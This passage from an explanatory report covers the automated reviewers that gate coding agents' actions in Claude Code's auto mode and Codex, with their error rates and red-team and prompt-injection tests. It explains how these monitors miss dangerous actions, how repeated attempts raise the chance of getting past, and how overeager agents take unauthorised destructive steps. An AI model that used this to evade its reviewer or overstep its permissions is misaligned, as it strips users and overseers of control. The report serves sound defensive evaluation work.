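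The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. The reviewer therefore misses some useful facts. For example, if an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

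Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. This gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. OpenAI says its Codex reviewer usually receives tool results too, and can run read-only checks to find missing information. This gives the reviewer more evidence but also exposes it to more hostile text.

Inside auto mode's reviewer, rules have four levels of priority, as Anthropic explains:

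- Hard denials come first, and nothing the user writes can lift them. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who really wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- Soft denials cover destructive actions such as production deployments.
- Exceptions can override a soft denial for routine work.
- A specific request from the user can also override a soft denial. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a branch's history on the server, but a request to do exactly that to a named branch does.

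The last condition resembles the re-entry check for Citigroup's traders, because the user has to supply the fact that makes the action dangerous. An approval normally covers only one action. Codex's override is similarly narrow because, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve one denied action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

Even a hard denial depends on the model's judgement, because the rules are written in ordinary prose and the model has to recognise that an action falls under them. A limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker still. The reviewer treats it as a reason to block, but it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

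Claude Code switches from auto mode to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the pending action. In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs at this point because nobody was there to ask. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action in such runs but lets the agent continue.

### Misses and false alarms

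Anthropic's March account gives error rates for the reviewer's two stages. The first stage makes a fast yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flagged.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overreaching actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
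| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer with these rates would block about five safe actions for each dangerous one it caught. That is tolerable when the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm.

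A limit on repeated attempts matters because an agent can try different commands for the same unwanted purpose. If each command had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% within three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 84% in an unattended run with ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and the harness tells the agent not to work around a block.

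In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says it tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

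Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness independently. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. This is partly because the reviewer never receives edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. Anthropic lets these edits through because users can review them with version control. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that version control skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive.

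Of the 160 actions that the reviewer judged, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones. This is no better than guessing, and corresponds to a *d*′ of about zero in signal detection theory.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workloads differed. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and most real requests are probably clearer. They also tested an early version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since changed the model and given the reviewer more context, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Nobody appears to have repeated the test since. The best evidence so far is that auto mode works well when the command itself is clearly dangerous, but may work badly when the danger depends on what a vague request meant.

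### Outside tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the reviewer. Apollo then tested the reviewer again on held-out attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the reviewer caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This probably overstates the improvement slightly, because it includes the attacks used to strengthen the reviewer.

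Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes open problems, such as what counts as authorisation when a task runs for days and how early a reviewer should step in, but gives no error rates of its own. Neither Apollo nor Anthropic states whether Anthropic paid for the work. Apollo sells a monitoring product for agents.

Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs. It measured how often prompt injection succeeded, in which an attacker places text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer was 5.83%.

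This comparison is better evidence about the models than about the reviewers. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against OpenAI's model, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access, and about 69% less often with the reviewer. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which may also have affected how well they worked on each company's products. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

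The true success rate may also be above zero, even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the formula for seeded tests would put the rate below 0.42% at 95% confidence. But repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than ten new scenarios would. Counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the upper bound to about 4%.

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode. Willison (2026) took the attack seriously in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, and Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it succeeded in three or four of every five runs. Rehberger cautions that such small samples do not give a general success rate. The commissioned result does not give one either, because a fixed set of attacks cannot show how well a reviewer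 works against someone who keeps looking for new ones.

None of these tests estimates the risk in ordinary work. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. Ordinary users are more likely to encounter an overeager agent than a determined attacker.

### Tests of other reviewers

OpenAI's tests of its Codex reviewer resemble Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection attacks in three categories. The injection figure drops to 90.2% when they include other categories, such as destructive deletions, although they consider many of the extra misses too minor to block. In the sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 it judged, and only three of those denials led to a question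 to the user. OpenAI's red team still misled the reviewer, and the company does not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

Independent researchers have mostly tested reviewers built from openly available models. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) used cases where the same operation is sometimes authorised and sometimes not. The results below come from 1,181 cases based on OpenFGA, a system for recording who may do what.

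| Reviewer | Unauthorised operations approved | Authorised operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 258 of 436 (59%) | 100 of 745 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family | 1 of 436 (0.2%) | 10 of 745 (1.3%) |
| Safeguard | 11 of 436 (2.5%) | 168 of 745 (23%) |

Automated reviewers range from near-perfect to nearly useless depending on the model, so a company that switches to a smaller model to save money should repeat its tests.

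A safeguard's settings also affect how many legitimate actions it blocks and how many attacks it misses. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions by default but 18 of them at its strictest setting. A component trained to recognise hostile text caused 14 of those 18 blocks by misclassifying ordinary actions as attacks. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines reviewers that look for signs that outside text influenced an action. At settings that flagged no authorised actions, the reviewers missed 62.5% or 75% of the unauthorised ones, depending on the model. Outside text can influence an action that the user also wants, so stricter settings catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work.

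### Upkeep and shared errors

Someone has to keep these barriers up to date. By default, auto mode trusts only the current project and the code servers connected to it when the session starts, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. An administrator can list trusted sites and services, but omissions block legitimate work and abandoned entries leave a gap. A user can do more damage by writing custom hard denials and forgetting the marker that keeps the default ones, because this removes the built-in rule against leaking data.

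Claude Code can draft the list of trusted services from the user's project and recent commands. The user accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only afterwards. This saves work but adds another approval step, and one hasty approval can change how the automated reviewer treats thousands of later actions.

The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistake. Both read the same CLAUDE.md file, so if it wrongly describes a live database as a test copy, both may accept a command that erases it. They also usually run on models from the same family, and if the standard reviewer is unavailable, Claude Code can use the session's own model to review. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Removing the agent's explanations keeps the reviewer from adopting its reasoning,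 but the reviewer can still reach the same wrong conclusion independently. Anthropic's accounts of auto mode do not compare its reviewer with one from another developer, so how much the agent's and reviewer's errors overlap is unknown.

A sandbox's limits hold even when the agent misunderstands the situation, which is a good reason to use one together with a reviewer. In the example of the mislabelled database, a read-only credential would prevent the loss even if the agent, the reviewer and the user all believed the database was a test copy.

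Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes production changes, and auto mode alone does not ensure this. Its automated reviewer blocks production deployments by default, but a user can lift the block with a specific request, and the deployment then runs without anyone seeing the final command. A team can add an ask rule so that Claude Code prompts a person before running deployment commands. However, according to the documentation, Claude Code applies the ask rule before the action reaches the reviewer, so the person's approval apparently replaces the automated check. A team that wants both checks would have to add the second one itself, for instance with a script that Claude Code runs before each command.
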